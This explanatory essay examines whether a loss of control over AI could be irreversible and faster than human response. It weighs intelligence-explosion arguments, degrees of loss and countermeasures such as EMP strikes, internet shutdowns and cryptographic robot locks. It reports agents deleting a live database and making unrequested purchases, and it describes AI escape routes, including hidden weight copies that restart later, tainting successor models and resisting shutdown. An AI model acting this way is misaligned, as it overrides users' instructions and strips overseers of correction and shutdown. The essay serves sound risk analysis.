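# Whether a loss of control over AI could be irreversible and faster than human response

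## The argument and the terms it uses

Loss of control over AI means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only at very high cost or not at all. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts. Some researchers think people could lose control permanently, and faster than they could respond. They think this could happen if AI does AI research. If AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, progress that used to take years might take months, and people might act too late.

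Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome of losing control over AI, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

### How companies make and use AI

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It is a network of simple computing units, and the strengths of the connections between them (its weights) determine what it does. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, software runs enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. In later stages, developers reward the model for outputs they want and penalise the others. Engineers choose the examples and rewards,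 but they don't write the model's rules by hand and can't fully predict how it will behave.

A model is aligned if it uses its abilities as people intend, and misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, going to that spot had earned the same rewards as getting the coin, so the researchers could not have told from the rewards which of the two the AI had learned.

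An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Developers make one by giving a model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code. An AI that does AI research is an agent. For example, if someone asks it to make training cheaper, it writes code, runs an experiment, reads the result and tries again.

A developer that has trained a model can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers those copies could amount to. The paper, whose co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, puts OpenAI's capacity at roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's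 working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, which might turn out false. It also counts researchers without adjusting for duplicated ideas, which would make a million of them much less productive than the number suggests. Still, the bottom of the range is so far above current staffing that the argument would hold even if the effective number of researchers were much lower.

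A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies often use new models internally before releasing them to the public, and sometimes never release them. This is called internal deployment, and it is where AI would first do AI research on a large scale. By Anthropic's own count, AI was already doing 1% of the company's research and development work by itself in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% in August. Outsiders know these figures because Anthropic chose to publish them. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either do not adequately cover such internal use or do not specify what companies must report.

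### From Good's machine to the driver's reaction time

In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Later writers took up the version by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

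Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the passage's argument works only if the step repeats: the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building AI than the last. A weak form of this loop already exists. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun notes that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. An explosion requires the AI's contribution to grow until each round noticeably speeds up the next.

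Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations tend to omit this condition, which is the part that matters most for the question of control. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before it.

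Good's passage contains no comparison with the speed of human reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of that institute, made one in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argued that if an AI can grow in capability on a timescale that seems fast to people, plans that rely on people reacting to it and restraining it will probably fail in the long run. The more recent *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (AI Impacts, 2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, states the argument most plainly, in four steps. First, advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in technology and society. Second, faster change leaves people less able to steer events, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. Third, events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them. Fourth, a future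 that people have no part in choosing is likely to be bad by their own standards.

Grace, Young and Hart compare this with stopping a car. A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels while the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels about 28 metres before touching the pedal. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car hits it before the driver starts braking, however good the brakes are.

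It is a good comparison, and a generous one to the human side. A car holds its speed while the driver thinks, whereas an AI that improves itself would be speeding up. Nor does a car fight its brakes. (It does have brakes, which someone fitted before the journey began. That turns out to be the practical point of the whole argument.)

Two of the counterarguments that AI Impacts also lists bear on the argument's structure. The first is that the same reasoning would justify alarm about a wide range of technologies, many of which have turned out to be fine. This objection seems right against the four-step version, because it gives no reason why lost time could not be made up later. Answering it requires explaining what is special about AI, most obviously that AI might resist correction and that the loss might be permanent. The second counterargument is that AI would also speed up the detection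 of risks and the response to them. Ord expects AI capabilities to speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's understanding of what is going on, though nobody has yet observed this process at full strength.

### The six premises

With those additions, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI that does AI research could compress years of AI progress into months.
2. The result could be AI systems powerful enough to resist people who try to overrule them.
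3. People could miss the signs, or disbelieve them, until late.
4. People and institutions respond more slowly than events would move.
5. Because few organisations develop the most capable AI, few people could see or stop the process.
6. Past some point, people cannot regain control.

Conclusion: the means of correction must exist beforehand.

Chan and colleagues and most recent writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean the compression described in premise 1. Premise 6 describes the point of no return, after which correction no longer works. This point may come before anyone has suffered visible harm. Premise 6 is also stronger than the standard definition of loss of control, which includes cases where regaining control is possible but very costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as the critical one.

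A comparison between two lengths of time connects the premises. Response time is how long people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. The window for correction runs from the first evidence strong enough to justify action to the point of no return. Correction fails when response time is longer than the window. If, to use invented figures, noticing takes two months, deciding six and carrying out four, the response takes a year, which fits within a window of three years but not one of five months. If someone had already settled who may order a shutdown, and had built and tested the means to do it, deciding and carrying out might take only days, and five months would be enough. It follows that when events leave no time to build a remedy, only one that already exists can help.

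Only three of the six premises are essential to the conclusion. The first is that control cannot be regained past some point. Otherwise, a late response would still work, even if the delay caused harm. The second is that AI can resist human control, because people could respond at any time to an AI that anyone can switch off, however fast it improved. This resistance can be passive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes people handing important decisions to AI under competitive pressure until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene effectively. The third is that people respond too slowly, since the conclusion compares the speed of losing control with the speed of human response.

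The intelligence explosion and the missed signs, by contrast, are reasons to believe that the response would be too slow. An explosion would leave people less time to respond, and they would lose some of that time if the signs came late or were not believed. Neither is strictly necessary, because institutions that take years to act could be too slow even at AI's present pace of progress, or even with clear warning. Without either, though, people would have years of plain evidence to act on. They could still fail to act in time, but the argument would then depend on slow institutions alone and would be much less alarming.

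The concentration of development in a handful of companies aggravates the danger, but the argument does not depend on it. The other five premises would be unaffected if fifty companies were running the same process. Concentration could slow the response by keeping outsiders ignorant and leaving the decision to people who have an interest in continuing. It could also speed up the response, since a few companies are easier to watch than fifty.

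This structure affects how much any one objection weakens the argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts the published criticism of the intelligence explosion into doubts about its growth assumptions, proposed bottlenecks such as computing power, limits on self-improvement, and complaints about how people construct and present arguments for catastrophe. Most of this criticism targets premise 1. If the critics are right, people have more time, perhaps much more, and the conclusion becomes less urgent without becoming false. The paper also notes a complaint from the other side, that readers mistake a case with many possible paths to catastrophe for a single story in which every step must come true. Someone who gives each of the six premises an even chance and multiplies them gets less than 2%. This calculation is wrong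 because the conclusion needs only three of the premises, and because the premises are not independent, since an AI strong enough to resist correction is the main reason to think that people could not regain control.

The premises also support one another, which the list does not show. Ord observes that larger jumps in ability between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from moderately capable AI, so a faster intelligence explosion makes people more likely to miss warning signs. It would also widen the gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind, which concentrates development further. Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, made a related point in 2021 about warning shots, which are limited failures that show people a danger while they can still act on it. If highly capable AI arrives soon after the first such failures, researchers and policymakers have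 little time to learn from them.

The six premises do not include the claim that powerful AI would be misaligned. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI must have the abilities to undermine control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The premises cover the first condition at length but omit the second. A defender can reply that the conclusion is about preparation, which is needed as long as nobody can rule out misalignment in advance, and the coin experiment helps show why ruling it out is hard. The reply is fair, but it makes the word "must" in the conclusion depend on weighing the benefits of preparation against its harms. For example, Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. How much preparation is justified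 therefore depends on how likely misalignment is, which the premises do not address.

### Losing control to AI, or to people who command it

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They observe that one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost control. On their definition, people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and they say the potential for this has existed for a long time. The six premises concern only the narrower case of AI that nobody commands.

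A rough test for loss of control over AI is whether anyone could still order the AI to stop and have it stop. If a general uses obedient AI to overthrow a government, the citizens have lost control of their country, but the general still controls the AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that a person deliberately releases an AI to act on its own. By this test, that person has caused a loss of control if nobody can call the AI back.

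Several works distinguish the danger of humans losing control of AI from the danger of people using AI to concentrate power. Chan and colleagues discuss the loss of human oversight separately from the erosion of checks on power, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists an AI takeover and the concentration of power in "totalitarian states or antisocial individuals" as different challenges. The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. An AI that faithfully does whatever its owner intends removes much of the first danger, but it is also what a general would need to seize power.

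Seizures of power by humans and by AI still overlap in places. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) say in *AI-enabled coups* that most of their scenarios for a human seizure of power also apply to a seizure by AI, and that some safeguards protect against both, such as audits for secret loyalties in a model. A human seizure could also lead to one by AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check while it did so. If the AI were misaligned, it could take the power for itself.

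## What would make a loss of control irreversible

The claim that people could never regain control is the hardest of the argument's necessary premises to test, because nobody has yet lost control of an AI in that way. Writers also disagree about whether a "loss of control" has to be permanent. Bengio and colleagues use the term only where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, defines the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a loss that lasts ten minutes.

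Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a coding AI that wiped a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The European definition, read literally, covers both incidents, but the stricter one excludes them because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the European drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the EU market. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, in the loosest usage, even a chatbot that gets round one of its restrictions is technically out of control.

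Defining a loss of control as irreversible does not show how likely an irreversible loss is. If a maritime agency used the word "wreck" only for ships that nobody could refloat, every wreck in its records would be permanent, but a captain who had just run aground couldn't use that fact to estimate the chance of floating off on the next tide.

The mistake is easy to make because "loss of control" covers both kinds of event. Someone who counts disobedient agents to show that loss of control is common, then cites a definition that makes it permanent, can leave the impression that permanent loss is common. Sceptics can make the opposite error by inferring from the deleted database that people will always be able to shut an AI down. Whether a loss could be permanent depends on what would prevent recovery.

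### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to find out what people who write about loss of control have in mind. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that described an outcome concretely enough to price. They then placed each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set going. (They compare this to halting a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again.)

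From this they derived three degrees of loss of control. A deviation is easy to contain and does limited harm, up to about $1.4 billion, a limit they adapted from the US government's threshold for a cyberattack of national importance. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Of the 12 scenarios, none was a deviation, eight were bounded, and four were strict. All four strict scenarios end in human extinction. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports operate very slowly. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists removal.

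The chart is less informative about permanence than its axes suggest. Few of the scenarios contained enough detail to price persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the chart cannot show a brief but terrible disaster or a permanent loss of control that does little damage. They also left out human disempowerment, in which people live on but cannot overrule the AI, because it was too uncertain to price, although it is the case that matters most here. The eight bounded scenarios and four strict ones do not imply odds of two to one, because the count reflects which stories writers have told in detail, and extinction, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, is unusually easy to price.

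*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026 by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, treats a loss of control as irreversible when recovery is impossible rather than extremely costly. Besides extinction, this includes dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity, if they last indefinitely. Where recovery is costly but possible, the paper distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as an unintended runaway interaction between many AI systems. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash, suit accidental incidents. Against an adversarial AI, people would need measures that they can escalate step by step and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

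The countermeasures Gruetzemacher considers vary widely in how much they would disrupt. The mildest would affect no more than a single data centre. Stronger ones would shut down regional computing clusters and cut network connections. The most extreme is an emergency shutdown of power and production, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Regaining control that way might do so much harm that it would be hard to distinguish from defeat. A government might also never order such a shutdown, in which case having the option would make no difference.

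A loss of control can become irreversible in two ways. People may have no action left that would work, or the only actions that would work may have consequences they cannot accept. Most discussion focuses on the first, perhaps because it is more dramatic.

### Operation, damage and options

After a loss of control, people might be unable to stop the AI, undo the damage it has done, or regain the choices they had before. These losses don't always happen together. If an AI released a deadly virus and its developer switched the AI off the same afternoon, the developer would have regained control of the AI, but the epidemic would continue. A copy of an AI might also run for decades on a server that nobody can find and do no harm.

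The loss of options is less visible. Chin and colleagues stress that control exists at several levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For example, a town that cannot get rid of a nuisance program still governs itself. It would lose far more if its people could no longer decide how to run their courts or what their factories should make, even if every building were intact. Gruetzemacher similarly considers a recovery inadequate if it restores infrastructure but closes off future choices or concentrates power.

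The premise that a loss of control could be irreversible concerns whether people could take back control. Permanent damage is a reason for grief and caution, but it supports the premise only where it destroys the means of doing so. Many disasters that people call irreversible, including some that kill millions, would leave the survivors in charge.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks that day could come years before any AI visibly holds power.

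The driver in the stopping comparison shows why. The car travels 28 metres while the driver reacts and perhaps another 50 while braking, so a driver who first notices the obstacle from less than 78 metres away will hit it. Once the car passes that distance without the driver noticing, the crash is unavoidable, even though the car is still undamaged. If worn brakes need 80 metres to stop the car, the driver must notice the obstacle from at least 108 metres away. The point of no return for AI similarly depends on what means people have to stop it, and better means would move that point later.

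Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously.

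Two of these are political defeats, which are seldom final. A frightening accident could revive the case for a slowdown within a week, if the AI systems in use could still be switched off. Kokotajlo's definition is looser than "irreversible" because it concerns the influence of a particular group of people, who might lose theirs while governments keep plenty. The confined AI is a stronger example, though it too assumes that no state would stop the rivals by law or force. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose influence over several years rather than in one day, in which case they may never be able to say when they lost it, even afterwards.

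In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before AI makes the world economy grow noticeably faster, so economic statistics would be a poor guide to it. Faster growth requires AI cheap enough to replace workers everywhere, along with new factories and products, all of which takes years. Steering a political faction might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. If a misaligned AI could persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked, its position would improve with time, and it would not have to conquer anyone at this stage.

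Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not speed up much until about 1850. The parallel is good evidence that growth figures can lag behind a transfer of power, but not that the transfer would go unnoticed, since the conquered peoples were aware of it long before 1850. Kokotajlo calls the analogy far from perfect and accepts that the point of no return might also coincide with faster growth, or come years after it.

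### What could prevent recovery

**Copies.** Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. If an AI copied its weights to machines outside its developer's reach, shutting down the developer's servers would no longer stop it. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after such an escape in which the AI still depends on a few computers that people can identify. Later it might have hidden reserves. For example, it could split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that follows the news. Once people began relaxing their emergency measures, the program would reassemble the model and restart it, with the benefit of experience. Gruetzemacher concedes that such a model would run very slowly. But unless people also remove the threat, it can return when they lift the measures. The only sure methods are to keep the measures in place indefinitely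 or to replace the computers and networks altogether.

A copy of an AI that cannot run is only stored data. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. As long as people control these, copies make an AI hard to eradicate but do not make the loss of control irreversible.

**Successors.** An AI that helps to build the next model could influence that model's aims through the training examples it writes, the code it changes or the test results it reports. If it did, those aims would persist in the newer model even after people switched off the older one. One definition of loss of control, which *Signals in the Noise* takes from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes being unable to "revert the system to a previous safe state". Here, reverting requires a stored version from before the interference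 and somebody who knows which version that is. Storing versions costs little, but identifying the right one may be very hard, particularly if AI does the checking. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists ways of verifying that AI supervisors are trustworthy among its research priorities, because developers are already automating oversight.

**Dependence.** Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a loss of control that builds up over years, as organisations rely more on AI, people lose the skills it has replaced, and oversight weakens. Others call a broader version of this "gradual disempowerment". People could still switch the AI off, but they would depend on it too much to do so. This could happen even if the AI were neither hostile nor especially intelligent. Dependence is also the mechanism that people could most easily reverse, given time,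 because they could relearn the skills they lost.

**Physical force.** People can cut an AI's electricity as long as they can reach the power station and nothing stops them. If the AI still needs human technicians, they can also refuse to work. Armed robots could stop people from cutting the power, and maintenance robots would replace the technicians. Whether an AI could win a conflict with people, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage, depends on how powerful it becomes. But an AI that had won could also prevent people from rebuilding what they had lost, so force does more than dependence to make a loss of control permanent.

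Human extinction would make a loss of control irreversible, because nobody would be left to regain it. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, argues that causing human extinction would not be easy even for an AI. If he is right, extinction is a less likely route to a permanent loss of control, but the other routes are unaffected, because people can be powerless while still alive.

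The mechanisms are more dangerous in combination. If an AI had copies everywhere but relied on human power stations, people could cut its power. If it had robots but only one data centre, they could bomb the data centre. Neither method would work against an AI with many copies and its own defended power supply.

### Four test cases

The table applies the distinction between operation, damage and options to four cases.

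| Case | Can people stop the system? | Can they undo the damage? | Which options do they keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers | Yes | Not always | Nearly all |
| A developer releases an open-weight model | Not every copy | Not always | Most, but not recall |
| An AI runs infrastructure that nobody else can run | Yes, but the service stops too | Partly, by relearning the skills | Fewer as skills fade |
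| Humanity is extinct | No | No | None |

A loss of control is easiest to reverse when the model runs only on systems its developer controls, because the developer can turn it off. Most current AI products resemble this case, with users reaching the model over the internet. But if someone has stolen the weights, or the model has been rewriting the company's own systems, turning off the public service is little evidence that control has been restored. The model's work also remains after a shutdown, in other firms' software and perhaps in a successor that it helped to train.

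Releasing a model with open weights is irreversible. Anyone can download the trained parameters and use or modify them without restriction, and the developer cannot recall them. This is not a loss of control in the relevant sense, because each copy may still do exactly what its user tells it. Control is relative, as Chin and colleagues point out, and here it passes from the developer to thousands of strangers. But if someone later discovered that the model resists correction, every copy would have to be found and shut down. The Singapore Consensus describes a more immediate worry. Several developers report that they can no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping to make biological weapons, and others are close to releasing models of similar ability with open weights. Open-weight models currently lack effective safeguards against such misuse.

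Whether people can regain control of infrastructure from an AI depends partly on how long they need to replace it and how long they can go without the service. A city whose water supply only an AI can operate might have three days' supply in its reservoirs and need a year to train engineers to take over. If the AI does not interfere, the water keeps flowing during the training, and regaining control costs a year's salaries. If the AI obstructs the training, the city must either leave it in charge or switch it off and go without piped water for most of a year. Dependence alone therefore makes recovery expensive, while resistance from the AI makes it nearly impossible. The city might not find out whether the AI would resist until it tried to regain control.

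Extinction is the only one of the four cases that can be called permanent without judging what people could still think of, and would be willing to do, to reverse it.

### What could stop an AI that has spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, tested that judgement on the very hard case of an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise about a similar emergency. Vermeer looked at three measures that the United States might conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect.

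One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But each explosion would deliver a strong pulse to only about 100,000 square kilometres below it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Data centres might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its outside strength. The electricity grid would be more vulnerable, but people need it as much as the AI does, and possibly more if the AI has shielded robots and backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear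 attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Another measure is to shut down the internet, which would keep the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The large companies that run the internet's backbone could all stop announcing the routes by which data reaches their networks. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the AI might set up routes of its own through smaller networks.
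- **Disabling the address directory.** The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, so this is the more practical option. However, other servers keep copies of the directory, which would go on working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
- **Cutting physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, though, along with satellites and private cables, and nobody could cut them all in time.

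None of these would eradicate the AI. People would still have to do that by other means, and organise it without the internet.

The remaining measure is to use other AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. Restricting the hunter enough to keep it under control may leave it unable to beat an unrestricted opponent, but without those restrictions it may become a second rogue AI. The hunter could, however, use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Vermeer considers counter-AI more likely to work than the alternatives, but highly speculative.

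Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, that planning and coordination before a crisis could open up better options, and that prevention therefore matters most. This supports the irreversibility premise, but the analysis is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. It shows that one country, acting alone and unprepared against an AI that is already everywhere, has no reliable option. Many countries that had prepared together might do better. The measures are also unreliable for different reasons. The nuclear option would do appalling harm, and its effects on the AI are doubtful. Shutting down the internet might not work against a clever opponent, however much harm was accepted. Nobody knows enough about counter-AI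 to say whether it would work.

### Whether preparation can keep recovery possible

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, builds on it and concludes more hopefully that preparation can make recovery possible, though extremely costly, in cases where it would otherwise have been impossible. The idea draws on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, in which Vermeer and a RAND colleague, Heitzenrater, argue that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. People would not need to outthink it if they could make it depend on something it could not get by thinking.

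Gruetzemacher offers two examples. The first is to build robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control. The robot's hardware would check the authorisation, so changing its software could not bypass the check. If each authorisation lasted a week, a robot army would stop working within a week after people stopped renewing it. Forging an authorisation would take far more computation than anyone has, so the AI would have to steal the key or persuade somebody to use it. The second example is to give every large power station a physical shutdown that nobody can disable over a network, and to require two people on site to restart the station.

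A separate kind of preparation would make drastic measures survivable. With stores of food, medicine and spare power equipment, a government could shut down a network or a grid without starving its own population, and might therefore be willing to do it. A loss of control can become irreversible either because no available action works or because the action that works would do too much harm. Locks and switches address the first problem, but a country without stockpiles might never dare to use them.

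Preparation would greatly help the city with the AI-run waterworks. If its engineers practised running the pumps by hand and it stored a few weeks of water, a loss of control would mean an unpleasant month rather than a nearly hopeless situation. Preparation can do much less about open-weight models, because no one can recall the copies, although it can limit what they are able to reach. Extinction would leave no one to recover, so preparation can only help by preventing it.

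The method's weaknesses appear as the AI gets stronger. An authorisation lock protects people only from robots that have one, and an AI that controlled a factory could build robots without it. Any country that declined to require the locks would give the AI an opportunity to do this, and Gruetzemacher concedes that many such measures may have limited effect unless they apply worldwide. An AI could also persuade the people who hold the keys. The examples assume that systems secure today would withstand a superintelligence, which is much of what a doubter would want shown. The method also requires a complete list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and a single omission might defeat it. Gruetzemacher does not know which organisation could take on such a task.

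Gruetzemacher partly answers this by arguing that the locks don't have to be perfect. They are meant to take away the AI's reliable routes and leave it with risky ones, such as manipulating people, where it might fail or give itself away. An AI that cannot be confident of winning may decide not to try. That seems right for an AI that weighs its chances carefully and can wait. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month might take large risks anyway, as Gruetzemacher accepts.

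It is also unclear whether anyone will carry out these measures. Gruetzemacher calls them politically easier than slowing AI development, and they probably are, but also reports that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum reply to the RAND work, points out that if defenders could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would also be safe from rogue states that command one and from dangerous open-weight models. That is a good reason to try, but stopping a superintelligence every time is an ambitious goal, and nobody has tested such defences against an AI more capable than the people who designed them. The more modest claim that known engineering can keep particular kinds of loss recoverable for longer is much better supported, provided that people install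 the locks and switches before there is an AI able to interfere with them.

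## How fast AI research done by AI could become

Safeguards such as locks, switches and stockpiles take years to put in place. How far AI could advance in that time depends largely on whether AI takes over the research that improves it. Chan and colleagues think this could cause an intelligence explosion through better software, without new chips. Other researchers expect AI to speed up its own development for a while, then hit a bottleneck that adding more AI researchers can't fix, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

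### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems can do everything a developer's human researchers do. The developer runs as many copies as its chips allow and has them work on improving AI. One copy finds a way to halve the computation the model needs. Once the developer adopts the change, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement. A better training method has a similar effect, but it makes the researchers more capable instead of more numerous.

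AI research done by AI can lead to an intelligence explosion only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. If the workforce doubles but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, finding it takes just as long, and progress continues at the same pace. If the improvement is three times as hard to find, progress slows down.

Better chips would also enlarge the workforce, but they take years to manufacture and install, whereas a developer can use improved software almost immediately. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades (inventing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips), months (designing a better training process) and seconds (rewriting the instructions and tools that surround a model). The fastest loops probably achieve the least, because a model that only rewrites its own instructions soon runs out of improvements. In another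 loop, better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, leave this loop out of their main calculation because they expect it to be slower.

### A model of the loop

Ord and Chan and colleagues both start from a model that economists use for innovation. For fully automated research it becomes:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

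A is software efficiency, the amount of work the software does with a given amount of computation, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. C is computing power, so CA represents the number of AI researchers the developer can run. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is.

The outcome depends on the other two symbols. λ represents the loss from duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. β represents how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, efficiency would improve by the same percentage every year if β were 0, but by the same absolute amount, and so a shrinking percentage, if β were 1.

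Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = δC^λ A^(λ−β). If C is fixed and λ is greater than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. Differentiating gives dg/dt = (λ−β)g², so the faster progress is, the faster it accelerates. Solving that equation shows that the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value, g₀, after 0.9/((λ−β)g₀).

Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, so λ−β is 0.39. They also assume that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, a growth rate of 0.154 a month. The formula gives 0.9/(0.39 × 0.154), or 15 months from full automation to a tenfold pace. By then, software would be about 370 times as efficient as at the start. Chan and colleagues get 17 months, mainly because they assume the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, although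 progress would already be speeding up during it. At the tenfold pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, which A has once the terms of the equation are combined. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, where λ equals β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. Otherwise they can differ a good deal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2 for Chan and colleagues and 1.3 for Ord. (With the averages above, both happen to be 1.39, so a reader could mix them up and never notice.)

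The 15-month figure depends heavily on its inputs. For example, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that training efficiency improved about threefold a year over the past decade. It also cites a newer estimate of sixfold a year, which is close to what Chan and colleagues use. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

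| Assumption | Time from full automation to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01, efficiency doubles every 4.5 months | 15 months |
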